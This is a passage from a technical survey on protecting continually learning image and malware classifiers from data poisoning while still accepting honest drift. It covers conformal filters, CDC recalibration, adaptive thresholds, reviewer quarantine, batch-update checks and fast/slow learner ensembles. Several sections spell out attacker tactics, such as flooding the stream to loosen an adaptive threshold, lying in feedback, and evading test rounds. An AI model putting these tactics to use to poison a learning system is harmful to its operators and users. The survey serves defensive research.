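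The features changed mainly in how widely they varied. Moving the centre of the old data to match the new data did not help. Correcting both the centre and the spread closed about 75% of the gap when the correction used the true test statistics, but only about 38% when it used estimates from the stream.

A wider spread among honest photos can greatly increase false rejections. Suppose a filter refuses photos that are too far from an average in either direction, and honest photos follow a bell curve. If the curve becomes 27% wider but keeps the same centre, the false-rejection rate rises from 10% to about 19%. With α = 0.05, it rises from 5% to 12%, so the filter in the worked example would refuse 109 of the 900 familiar samples instead of 45. With α = 0.01, the rate more than quadruples.

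Some of the gap that Balachandran measured may come from how the training data were used rather than from change over time. The feature scaling was fitted to those data, and some of the networks had learned from them, so new inputs could look stranger even if nothing had changed. An operator who keeps calibration photos out of training avoids that part of the problem, but not the part caused by new cameras or new kitchenware.

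### Two explanations for the same stream

An increase in strange photos could come from drift or from an attack, and Balachandran's two-world theorem shows that an operator can't always tell which from unlabelled data. Loosening the filter in response might therefore let in poisoned photos.

This theorem gives the earlier limit on detection, α/(π + α(1 − π)). It compares a stream of honest samples that have drifted with one in which a share π is poison that looks exactly like the strangest honest samples. The scores in the two streams follow the same distribution, so a filter without labels has to treat them alike.

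At α = 0.1, the limit is 92% when 1% of the stream is poisoned, 69% at 5% and 53% at 10%. An operator who knew that the stream was poisoned and had not drifted could use the original threshold, which would catch all of this poison and refuse only 10% of honest samples.

The limit applies to what a filter can guarantee. If the poison is much stranger than any honest photo, a filter may catch more of it. An attacker who makes the poison look more ordinary than the theorem assumes can get more of it through.

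### Recalibrating without labels

Balachandran also proposes certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), which updates the threshold from an unlabelled stream that may contain unwanted samples. CDC estimates the share of unwanted samples without identifying them, then limits how much of the whole stream the filter refuses.

Suppose the operator has the scores of the last 4,000 photos and wants α = 0.1:

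1. CDC computes a conformal p-value for each photo against the old calibration set. If all the photos were honest and nothing had drifted, about 2,000 would have p-values above 0.5. Suppose only 1,800 do. CDC estimates the unwanted share as 1 − 1,800/2,000 = 10%.
2. It adds a margin for sampling error. At a typical confidence setting, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, which gives an upper estimate of 14.3%.
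3. It multiplies α by the remaining share, which gives 0.1 × (1 − 0.143) = 8.6%. After subtracting another 2.2 points for sampling error, it sets the threshold so that the filter refuses the strangest 6.4% of these photos.
4. It applies the threshold to later photos and repeats the calculation as new ones arrive.

If the true unwanted share is 10%, honest photos make up 90% of the stream. Even if every refused photo were honest, the false-rejection rate would be 8.6/90, or about 9.5%.

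This argument works only if CDC doesn't underestimate the unwanted share. Drift usually makes the estimate too high, because it lowers the p-values of honest photos. Poison with p-values above 0.5 lowers the estimate, because CDC counts it as honest. The argument therefore works only if drift raises the estimate at least as much as this poison lowers it, which the operator can't check without labels. The operator can instead assume a maximum unwanted share, such as 20%, and the bound then holds as long as the true share is no higher.

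Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs where drift had raised the false-rejection rate to at least 12% and at most 10% of the stream was unwanted. With CDC, the false-rejection rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, against a target of 10%. In the median run, CDC caught about 67% as many unwanted inputs as a detector calibrated on clean test data. This figure was 81% when 1% of the stream was unwanted and 54% when 10% was.

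These results are close to the theoretical limit, but Balachandran acknowledges that this doesn't mean CDC is nearly optimal. The unwanted inputs in the tests were not designed to resemble honest ones, so a better method might have caught more. CDC missed some unwanted inputs because of its safety margins, which kept false rejections well below the target.

CDC is also weak as a defence against poisoning because it limits refusals to about α(1 − π) of the whole stream. If an attacker supplies 20% of the stream and α = 0.1, the filter can refuse at most 8% of all samples. However strange the poison looks, at least 60% of it passes.

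In the worked example, CDC at α = 0.05 would treat all 100 strange samples as unwanted and refuse at most 45 samples. If all 45 were strange, they would include about 36 new objects and nine poisoned samples. Refusals of honest samples would fall from 117 to about 36, but the filter would catch only half as many poisoned samples as before.

The safety margins also require a lot of data. With the same estimated share and α = 0.05, but 1,000 photos instead of 4,000, the margins use up the whole allowance and the filter refuses nothing. Running CDC separately for each household object would therefore be impractical.

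The proof also assumes that the photos in the window are independent, but an attacker who chooses when to send poison can break this assumption. In the 840 runs where unwanted inputs arrived in bursts, the false-rejection rate was almost the same, averaging 4.1%. A version of the proof allows bursts, but with 4,000 samples in blocks of 100 its margin would be about 40 percentage points, so the filter would again refuse nothing.

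### When labels may be false

To separate the two cases in the theorem, the operator needs to know which teaching samples are honest. A sample's label can't provide this, because it only names an object and an attacker may have supplied it.

Suppose the system starts to receive photos of mugs labelled "tumbler". Honest users may have changed the word they use, or an attacker may be trying to confuse the two classes. If the photo-label pairs have the same distribution in both cases, the theorem applies to them just as it does to unlabelled photos.

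Labels help detect some attacks. A test that compares each sample with others sharing its label can catch a mug labelled "bowl" if honest users rarely make that mistake, even though the photo alone looks normal. The test may not catch falsely labelled photos that look like plausible drift. Trusted people could resolve some of these cases by checking samples, because their answers don't depend on the attacker.

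### Thresholds that follow a target rate

Another way to handle drift is to adjust the threshold after each error. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed this method for prediction sets. It replaces the fixed α with a working level α_t and updates it as follows:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of each step. In a teaching filter, an error would be refusing a correctly labelled honest sample.

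With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, each error lowers α_t by 0.00475, which loosens the filter. Each correct acceptance raises α_t by 0.00025. One error therefore offsets 19 correct acceptances, which keeps the long-run error rate near 5%.

The proof doesn't require exchangeability. If α_t falls below 0, the filter accepts everything, so there are no errors and α_t rises again. If it exceeds 1, the filter refuses everything and α_t falls. Because α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ, the updates must nearly cancel over time. After T samples, the difference between the average error rate and α is at most

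(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

If α₁ is also 0.05, the bound is about 191/T. After 10,000 samples, the average error rate must be between about 3% and 7%, but after 1,000 the bound is too loose to be of much use. A larger γ tightens the bound and speeds up adaptation to drift, but it makes α_t fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on predictions of the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target error rate of 10%. Its error rate stayed close to the target for all 12. They highlighted four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

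*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the stream. If air fryers made up 5% of honest samples, a filter could refuse all of them, accept everything else and meet a 5% target exactly.

Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström point out that the guarantee doesn't need a conformal predictor. Even random prediction sets would meet the target, as long as they include every label when α_t is 0 or below and none when it is 1 or above. An operator could therefore adjust an ordinary confidence threshold in the same way and use all the trusted photos for training. But meeting the target doesn't show that the filter refuses the right samples.

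### How an attacker could steer the threshold

The update requires knowing whether each refusal was a mistake. In volatility forecasting, the true value soon becomes known, but the operator of a teaching system usually doesn't know whether a refused sample was legitimate.

Counting every refusal as an error would let the attacker control the filter. Suppose α_t starts at 0.05 and there are 99 calibration photos, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The attacker sends nine meaningless images in a row, each with p = 0.01. The filter refuses them all, which lowers α_t to 0.00725. Since this is below the smallest possible p-value, the filter accepts the next 11 samples, whatever they contain. After that, it can refuse only about one in 20 of the attacker's images.

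When honest users are present, the filter still refuses only about 5% of the stream in the long run. An attacker whose very strange samples make up 20% of the stream can therefore get about three-quarters of them accepted.

The attacker could also make the filter stricter by submitting a thousand ordinary, correctly labelled photos in a row, which would raise α_t from 0.05 to 0.30. The filter would then refuse about 30% of honest samples until those refusals brought α_t back down.

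Asking users to report mistaken refusals would not solve this, because attackers can lie in their reports. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies the effects of wrong feedback. Falsely reporting an error loosens the threshold, and hiding a real error tightens it. The bias depends largely on the number of false reports minus the number of hidden errors, divided by the number of rounds, T. The paper's bound also includes a term for the drift that builds up when wrong reports push the threshold outside its useful range.

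In a test on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images with a target error rate of 10%, random mistakes in the feedback made the prediction sets larger and larger. Most predictions are correct, so random mistakes create more false reports of errors than they hide. If each report is wrong with probability p, a true error rate e produces a reported rate of e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p. The threshold settles when the reported rate equals α, which gives

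e = (α − p)/(1 − 2p)

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the true error rate falls to 5.6%. Once p reaches 0.1, the threshold rises until the prediction set includes every label. For a filter with α = 0.05, false complaints about 5% of all samples would make it accept everything.

One of the two partial repairs that Wang, Zecchin and Simeone propose is to ignore feedback that must be false. For example, if the threshold is so loose that every sample passes, a report of a mistaken refusal can't be true. Ignoring such feedback stops the threshold from moving ever further out of range, but false reports still affect the threshold whenever the filter accepts some samples and refuses others.

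The other repair runs occasional test rounds with the threshold set to an extreme, where the correct feedback is known. It uses the reports from these rounds to estimate the feedback's error rate, then corrects later updates. For errors that aren't random, the guarantee is useful only if the feedback rarely switches between true and false. An attacker who recognised the test rounds could report truthfully during them and lie otherwise. In a teaching filter, the test rounds would also admit poison unless the operator kept those samples out of training.

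*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) allows the attacker to choose each sample after seeing the learner's earlier decisions. The learner finds out the true label only when its prediction set contains it. This resembles a filter that learns the truth only about the samples it accepts. However, the method aims to control how often the set misses the true label, so it doesn't limit how many false labels pass.

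The safest option is to update α_t only from trusted photos, so that the attacker can't influence the updates. But the operator then needs a continuing supply of trusted photos. With γ = 0.005, it takes almost 10,000 of them to guarantee an average rejection rate within two percentage points of the target, and the guarantee still covers only honest samples that resemble those photos.

### Whose samples the filter refuses

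An overall false-rejection rate can hide large differences between groups of users, as it can between classes. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that detectors may base what counts as normal on the majority's behaviour, and so may flag minority groups significantly more often.

For example, the household classifier's filter could meet its overall target while refusing many of blind users' photos because they are badly framed. The classifier would then learn little from those users' photos, so the filter may keep treating them as out-of-distribution and refusing them.

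*FairOD* (2020) defines two measures that could help an operator find differences in refusal rates between groups. A group's flag rate is the share of its samples that the detector flags, and its base rate is the share that are outliers. A poisoning filter would need slightly different measures, because a badly framed photo can be an outlier and still be legitimate. The operator would have to compare refusal rates among samples known to be legitimate, which requires trusted photos from each group.

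Calibrating each group separately would bound each group's false-rejection rate, but every group would need its own calibration photos, and far more of them if each object also had its own calibration set. The filter would also have to know which group a user belongs to. If users could choose their group, an attacker would choose the one with the loosest threshold.

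## Telling new examples from poisoned ones after refusal

The filter gives a photo of a new object the same score as an equally strange poisoned photo. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 samples, a filter with α = 0.05 refused 45 familiar photos, 72 photos of new objects and 18 poisoned ones. An operator who deletes all 135 also loses the 117 that were not poisoned. The operator could instead quarantine them, storing them without training on them until other information shows which ones are safe to use.

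| Extra information | Does it restore refused novelty? | Does it limit accepted poison? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert checks of single samples | Yes | Only if experts also check accepted samples | Staff time |
| Tests on groups of samples | Only after someone finds out why the group is unusual | It can reveal poison that looks normal one sample at a time | Waiting for enough samples |
| Checks on how a batch changed the model | No | Yes, if attacks are rare | Honest batches that the check discards |
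| Two learners with different speeds | No | Yes, for a while | A clean validation set |

### Sending refused samples to experts

Malware researchers have used conformal tests to choose files for expert review since 2017, when Jordaney and colleagues published Transcend. Barbero and colleagues followed it in 2022 with Transcendent, the drift detector that Yang and colleagues later attacked. Both systems hold back files that fit the classifier's past data poorly, so that an analyst can decide what they are.

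According to *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024), Transcendent divides the training data into several parts and uses each in turn as the calibration set for a classifier trained on the rest. A new file's p-value is the share of calibration files with the same predicted class whose uncertainty is at least as high. Rotating the parts lets every trusted example help with both training and calibration, whereas the simpler filter has to keep its calibration photos out of training. However, the operator has to train several classifiers, which He and colleagues criticise as time-consuming.

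In the worked example, staff who checked all 135 refused photos could restore the 117 honest ones. They would also have to check the other 865 samples to find the two poisoned photos that the filter had accepted. Recovering new examples that were wrongly refused therefore takes much less checking than finding missed poison.

Checking photos of a new object also gives the filter calibration examples. Once staff have approved 19 photos of air fryers, the filter can refuse a badly fitting photo with that label at α = 0.05. Until then, staff should check every photo with the new label, because calibrating only on refused photos would make the filter too lenient.

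### How much review an operator can afford

*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps reach the Google Play store each day, while an average company can manually review about 80. At α = 0.05, a conformal filter could hold back 500 familiar apps a day, about six times what the reviewers can handle. Lowering α to 0.008 would reduce this to 80, which would still leave reviewers no time for anything new.

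McFadden and colleagues try to use reviewers more efficiently by training one system to either classify each Android app as harmless or malware, or reject it. The system receives a reward for a correct classification and an equal penalty for a wrong one. Both are ten times larger for malware, which makes up about 10% of the apps, and both are larger for newer apps, to favour recent data.

The rewards discourage unnecessary reviews. If the system rejects an app that it would have classified correctly, it loses ten times the reward it would have earned. If it rejects one that it would have misclassified, it gains only a tenth of the penalty it avoided. Every rejection also reduces the reward by a fixed amount. Even without that reduction, rejecting an app earns a positive reward on average only if the classification would have been wrong about 99% of the time.

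McFadden and colleagues trained the system on the first year of two datasets and tested it on later years. They measured the F1 score, which penalises both missed malware and false alarms, and averaged it over time. With rejection, the system beat the best of the other classifiers by 14.5 points on average, although the gain varied widely between settings.

On one dataset, a version trained only to classify scored 60.8 without rejections and 74.9 with 400 rejections a month. Those rejections covered roughly 9% of the apps, if the apps were spread evenly over the three years of data. Part of the improvement presumably came from removing difficult apps from the score, so the higher score doesn't show that the classifier had learned anything new.

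In DREAM, a system by He and colleagues, experts instead give more information about each file. The system contains an autoencoder whose internal features represent behaviours such as remote control or stealthy downloads. If the classifier's results differ for a file and its reconstruction, DREAM treats the file as drifted. An analyst can then correct both the label and the list of behaviours, and DREAM uses these corrections to update the classifier and the detector. DREAM can also add an output for a new malware family, so the review can restore examples of new families as well as changed examples of old ones.

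The extra information helped most when analysts checked few files. Compared with ordinary retraining on corrected labels, DREAM raised the F1 score by 168% when analysts checked 10 files, but by only 6% when they checked 100. According to He and colleagues, analysts could also check over 80% fewer files and still get an updated classifier with 90% accuracy.

Neither study tested its method against deliberate poisoning of the training data. Both studies' results depend on accurate labels, and McFadden and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that attackers have poisoned before.

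### What an attacker can do to the reviewers

An attacker can waste the reviewers' time with samples that never enter the training data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that poisoned samples can look especially useful to label because they seem to come from something new. Even if the expert recognises them as poison, the time and money spent reviewing them are lost.

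In the worked example, suppose staff can check 135 photos and an attacker adds 1,000 meaningless images to the stream. If the filter refuses 900 of them, the quarantine grows from 135 photos to 1,035. A random selection of 135 would include only about nine of the 72 refused photos of new objects. The operator could group similar images before review, but an attacker can vary the added images.

Reviewers may also approve harmful samples that are correctly labelled. In the bait attack, one version of their image-corruption attack, Pawlak and colleagues corrupted images from only half the classes in a batch and left the labels correct. The model could then separate the classes by the corruption instead of learning what the objects looked like.

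For example, an attacker could send sharp photos of rice cookers and blurred photos of air fryers. A reviewer would see correctly labelled objects, and a little blur wouldn't seem suspicious in a single photo. But the learner might associate blur with air fryers. The reviewer would have to compare the two classes to notice the problem.

### Looking at many samples together

Samples that look normal individually may form an unusual group. Suppose the classifier receives 60 photos labelled "stockpot" in a week. If they resemble the calibration photos, about 12 should have p-values between 0.05 and 0.25. If 24 do, the filter accepts them all at α = 0.05, but the chance of seeing 24 or more is only about 0.03% if the photos are independent and their p-values are evenly spread.

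A running version of this test can detect a change as it happens. The operator starts with a number equal to 1 and, for each new p-value p, multiplies it by

1/(2√p)

For unpoisoned, familiar samples, the multiplier averages 1. A p-value of 0.0625 doubles the number, while any p-value above 0.25 reduces it. Seven p-values of 0.0625 in a row raise it from 1 to 128, even though each sample passes at α = 0.05. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the number has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the operator can use 100 as the alarm threshold.

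The shared calibration set makes the p-values slightly dependent, so false alarms can become more common over a long stream. An attacker can also avoid the alarm by crafting poisoned samples whose p-values are spread like those of ordinary samples.

By Balachandran's two-world theorem, an alarm can't always show whether a new camera or an attack caused it. A group test can still make review more efficient, because staff can investigate one unusual group instead of judging every photo separately. It restores refused new examples only if that investigation shows the group is honest.

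Retraining automatically after each alarm would be dangerous. Many systems respond to drift by training a new classifier on recent samples, so an attacker who causes a false alarm may also supply much of the new training data. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that poisoned samples sent during real drift can instead slow the system's adaptation, because they contradict the legitimate ones.

### Separating real drift from hostile drift

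Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of hostile drift. In an instance-based attack, the attacker sends separate corrupted samples, such as photos with wrong labels. In a concept-based attack, the samples form a coherent group, as real examples of a new class would. Concept-based attacks are harder to detect because methods that look for isolated outliers may miss them.

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish hostile drift from real drift by assuming that real drift becomes more common as the stream continues, while poison makes up a small share of the data and may come and go. Their detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent samples and their labels. It measures the average reconstruction error in each small batch and follows the trend. The detector signals drift when the trend in one batch no longer helps to predict the trend in the next.

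The detector has to keep learning, so an attacker could poison it too. One safeguard limits the influence of samples with extreme errors, and another switches off inputs that look corrupted. When Korycki and Krawczyk removed these safeguards one at a time, they found that limiting the influence of extreme errors helped more against separate corrupted samples, while switching off inputs helped more against coherent groups of them.

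The detector was tested on 12 data streams, each with at least a million samples. In one test, between 5% and 25% of the samples had random wrong labels. The other test added between 10 and 100 artificial groups of 250 samples. In the reported results, the detector did better than five standard ones on every stream, and the classifier's accuracy never fell sharply, even with 25% wrong labels.

The size of the advantage is hard to judge. The paper defines its summary measure as the share of performance lost to the attack, so lower values should be better, but it treats higher values as better. The attacks, which were random label changes and artificial groups, were also not designed to evade the detector, so they don't show what an attacker could do after studying how the detector works.

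The detector's assumption fits some kinds of novelty better than others. If most users buy phones with new cameras, the change will spread and last, so the detector may let the classifier adapt. But the first air fryers are a small, coherent group, much like the artificial groups in the test, which made up at most 2.5% of a stream even when there were 100 of them. A detector that learned to ignore those groups could also ignore a rare but legitimate new class.

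### Checking two updates in a row

Another approach is to check how training on a batch changes the model. Hu and Duan's task-to-task check compares two consecutive updates to avoid flagging a clean batch as an attack when it repairs earlier damage.

The idea is easiest to see when the model is a single number, w. Let y(t) be the average of batch t, and let c control how strongly the model stays near its previous value:

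w(t) = (1 − c)y(t) + c·w(t − 1)

If we take the latest update and subtract c times the one before, the older state of the model cancels out:

[w(t) − w(t − 1)] − c[w(t − 1) − w(t − 2)] = (1 − c)[y(t) − y(t − 1)]

The result depends only on the difference between the last two batches. Suppose c = 0.9 and honest mugs average 2, but earlier poison has moved the model to 5. Two honest batches move it first to 4.7 and then to 4.43. The updates are −0.3 and −0.27, so the check gives −0.27 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0. If the second batch is instead poisoned and averages 12, the model moves from 4.7 to 5.43, and the check gives 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.

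For larger models, Hu and Duan use matrices to do the same thing in the directions that both batches affect. If the size of the result exceeds a threshold, the procedure discards both batches and restores the model to its state before them, because it can't identify which of the two was poisoned.

Hu and Duan prove that this works for linear regression under several assumptions. All honest batches follow the same underlying relation between inputs and labels, the attacker changes only the labels, and the batches together contain information about every feature. If the attacker poisons K of T batches, the expected squared error in the model's parameters is at most of the order of

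K²/(εT)

where ε limits the chance of ever flagging two honest batches in a row. With K fixed, the error shrinks towards zero as more batches arrive. Doubling the number of poisoned batches can quadruple the bound, so the learner would need four times as many batches to bring it back down.

The theoretical threshold is very loose because it rests on few assumptions about the noise. It equals √(T/ε) times the typical size of the noise in the check. With T = 100 batches and ε = 0.05, that is about 45 times the typical size, so a fairly large attack could pass. Hu and Duan derive a tighter threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

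The experiments used a simpler rule that flagged a result if it was well above the recent average. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 2.5 times the average of the previous five results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each had 100 batches of 500 images, ten of them poisoned. The rule detected all the attacks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of a learner that was never attacked.

These attacks were probably easy to detect. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features of every image in a poisoned batch and made no attempt to hide the change. The honest batches were also random parts of the same dataset, so none of them introduced a new class or a new camera. The results therefore don't show how often the check would reject legitimate new kinds of data.

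The equation for the single-number model suggests that the check would often refuse honest new examples. A sudden honest change makes y(t) − y(t − 1) large, just as an attack does. If the change continues, later batches resemble each other and the result returns to zero, but the same happens with a steady attack. The check can limit how much poison is accepted, but it cannot identify which refused samples should be reconsidered.

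The procedure discards two batches at a time, so an isolated attack can make it discard an honest batch along with the poisoned one. Hu and Duan acknowledge that discarding batches becomes useless when nearly all of them are poisoned, because the learner would have nothing left to learn from.

Keeping some clean examples can protect the learner in a different way. In the same experiments, a learner that mixed stored images from earlier batches into its training coped better with the occasional attacks than one that used only a penalty. It did worse when the attacker added carefully chosen noise to every batch, so stored examples don't replace the other checks.

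### Measuring how far a batch moves the network

Pawlak and colleagues also check the model after each batch, which they call a task. Their defence saves the model, trains on the new task and compares the two versions:

1. It runs the task's images through the old and new networks and averages the activations, which are the values that each layer produces.
2. For each layer, it measures the distance between the old and new averages.
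3. It adds up these distances from the first layer to the last and measures how steeply the total rises, expressed as an angle.
4. If the angle is larger than a threshold, it restores the old model and skips the task.

Suppose the distances in four layers are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The running total rises from 0.2 to 1.4 over three steps, an average of 0.4 per layer, which gives an angle of about 22°. If a poisoned task produces distances of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the running total rises by an average of 0.9 per layer and the angle is about 42°.

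The defence sets its threshold using an early task in the stream that the operator assumes is clean. It trains on this task several times with different random seeds and takes a high value of the resulting angles, such as the maximum or the 90th percentile, as the threshold. If the task is poisoned or unusually easy, the threshold may be wrong for all later tasks.

Pawlak and colleagues built a test set of ten-class tasks from CIFAR-100, in which 92% of the tasks were clean and 8% poisoned. With so few poisoned tasks, even a modest false-alarm rate can make the defence skip more clean tasks than poisoned ones. If it flagged 10% of the clean tasks, then out of every 100 tasks it would skip about nine clean ones and at most eight poisoned ones.

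Unlike Hu and Duan's random batches, these tasks contained different groups of classes, so the test included some unpoisoned data of a new kind. The images still came from one dataset and had a similar style. If a new group of users submitted naturally blurred photos, those photos could change the network in much the same way as the corruption attack, and the defence might skip them.

The method can undo the damage from a fully poisoned task after the filter has accepted it, but it doesn't recover new examples that the filter refused. When the method flags a task that contains both poisoned and honest samples, it discards the honest ones too.

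### Combining a fast learner with a slow one

Collinge and colleagues offer an alternative that limits damage without rejecting anything. They train two classifiers on the same stream, one with a high learning rate and one with a low rate, and combine their probabilities:

f = λ·f_fast + (1 − λ)·f_slow

After each step, the system adjusts the weight λ to reduce the combined model's error on a validation set. When the stream is clean, the fast classifier should adapt better and get more weight. During an attack, the fast classifier also learns the poisoned examples faster, so the weight should shift to the slow one.

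Collinge and colleagues trained two classifiers, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001, on 10,000 handwritten digits. They then started an attack designed to raise the overall error, with poison making up 17% of the stream. They kept λ between 0.08 and 0.92 so that neither classifier lost all its influence. λ was 0.92 before the attack, gradually fell to 0.08 during it, and returned to 0.92 after the fast classifier had recovered.

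Suppose poisoned examples have led the fast classifier to give a mug a 99% probability of being a bowl, while the slow classifier still gives 10%. When the weight on the fast classifier is λ = 0.92, the combined probability is about 92%, so the system calls the mug a bowl. At λ = 0.08, the combined probability is about 17%. This protection starts only after λ falls, so some users may see wrong answers first.

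A patient attacker could still poison the slow classifier. If the classifier stored a class mean and updated it at a rate of 0.0001, about 6,900 identical poisoned samples in a row would move the mean halfway to the attacker's value, compared with seven for the fast classifier.

As with Reject On Negative Impact, a targeted attack may not show up in the validation set, which held only 200 clean samples here. Collinge and colleagues mention that the operator could use the most recent training samples instead, but an attacker could then influence both the classifiers and the weight between them.

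This method doesn't recover samples that the filter has refused, since neither classifier trains on them. It can also hide what the system learned from new samples that the filter accepted. If the fast classifier has just learned to recognise air fryers when an attack begins, the system may stop recognising them when it shifts to the slow classifier. The fast classifier may still recognise air fryers after the attack, as long as the poison hasn't overwritten what it learned.
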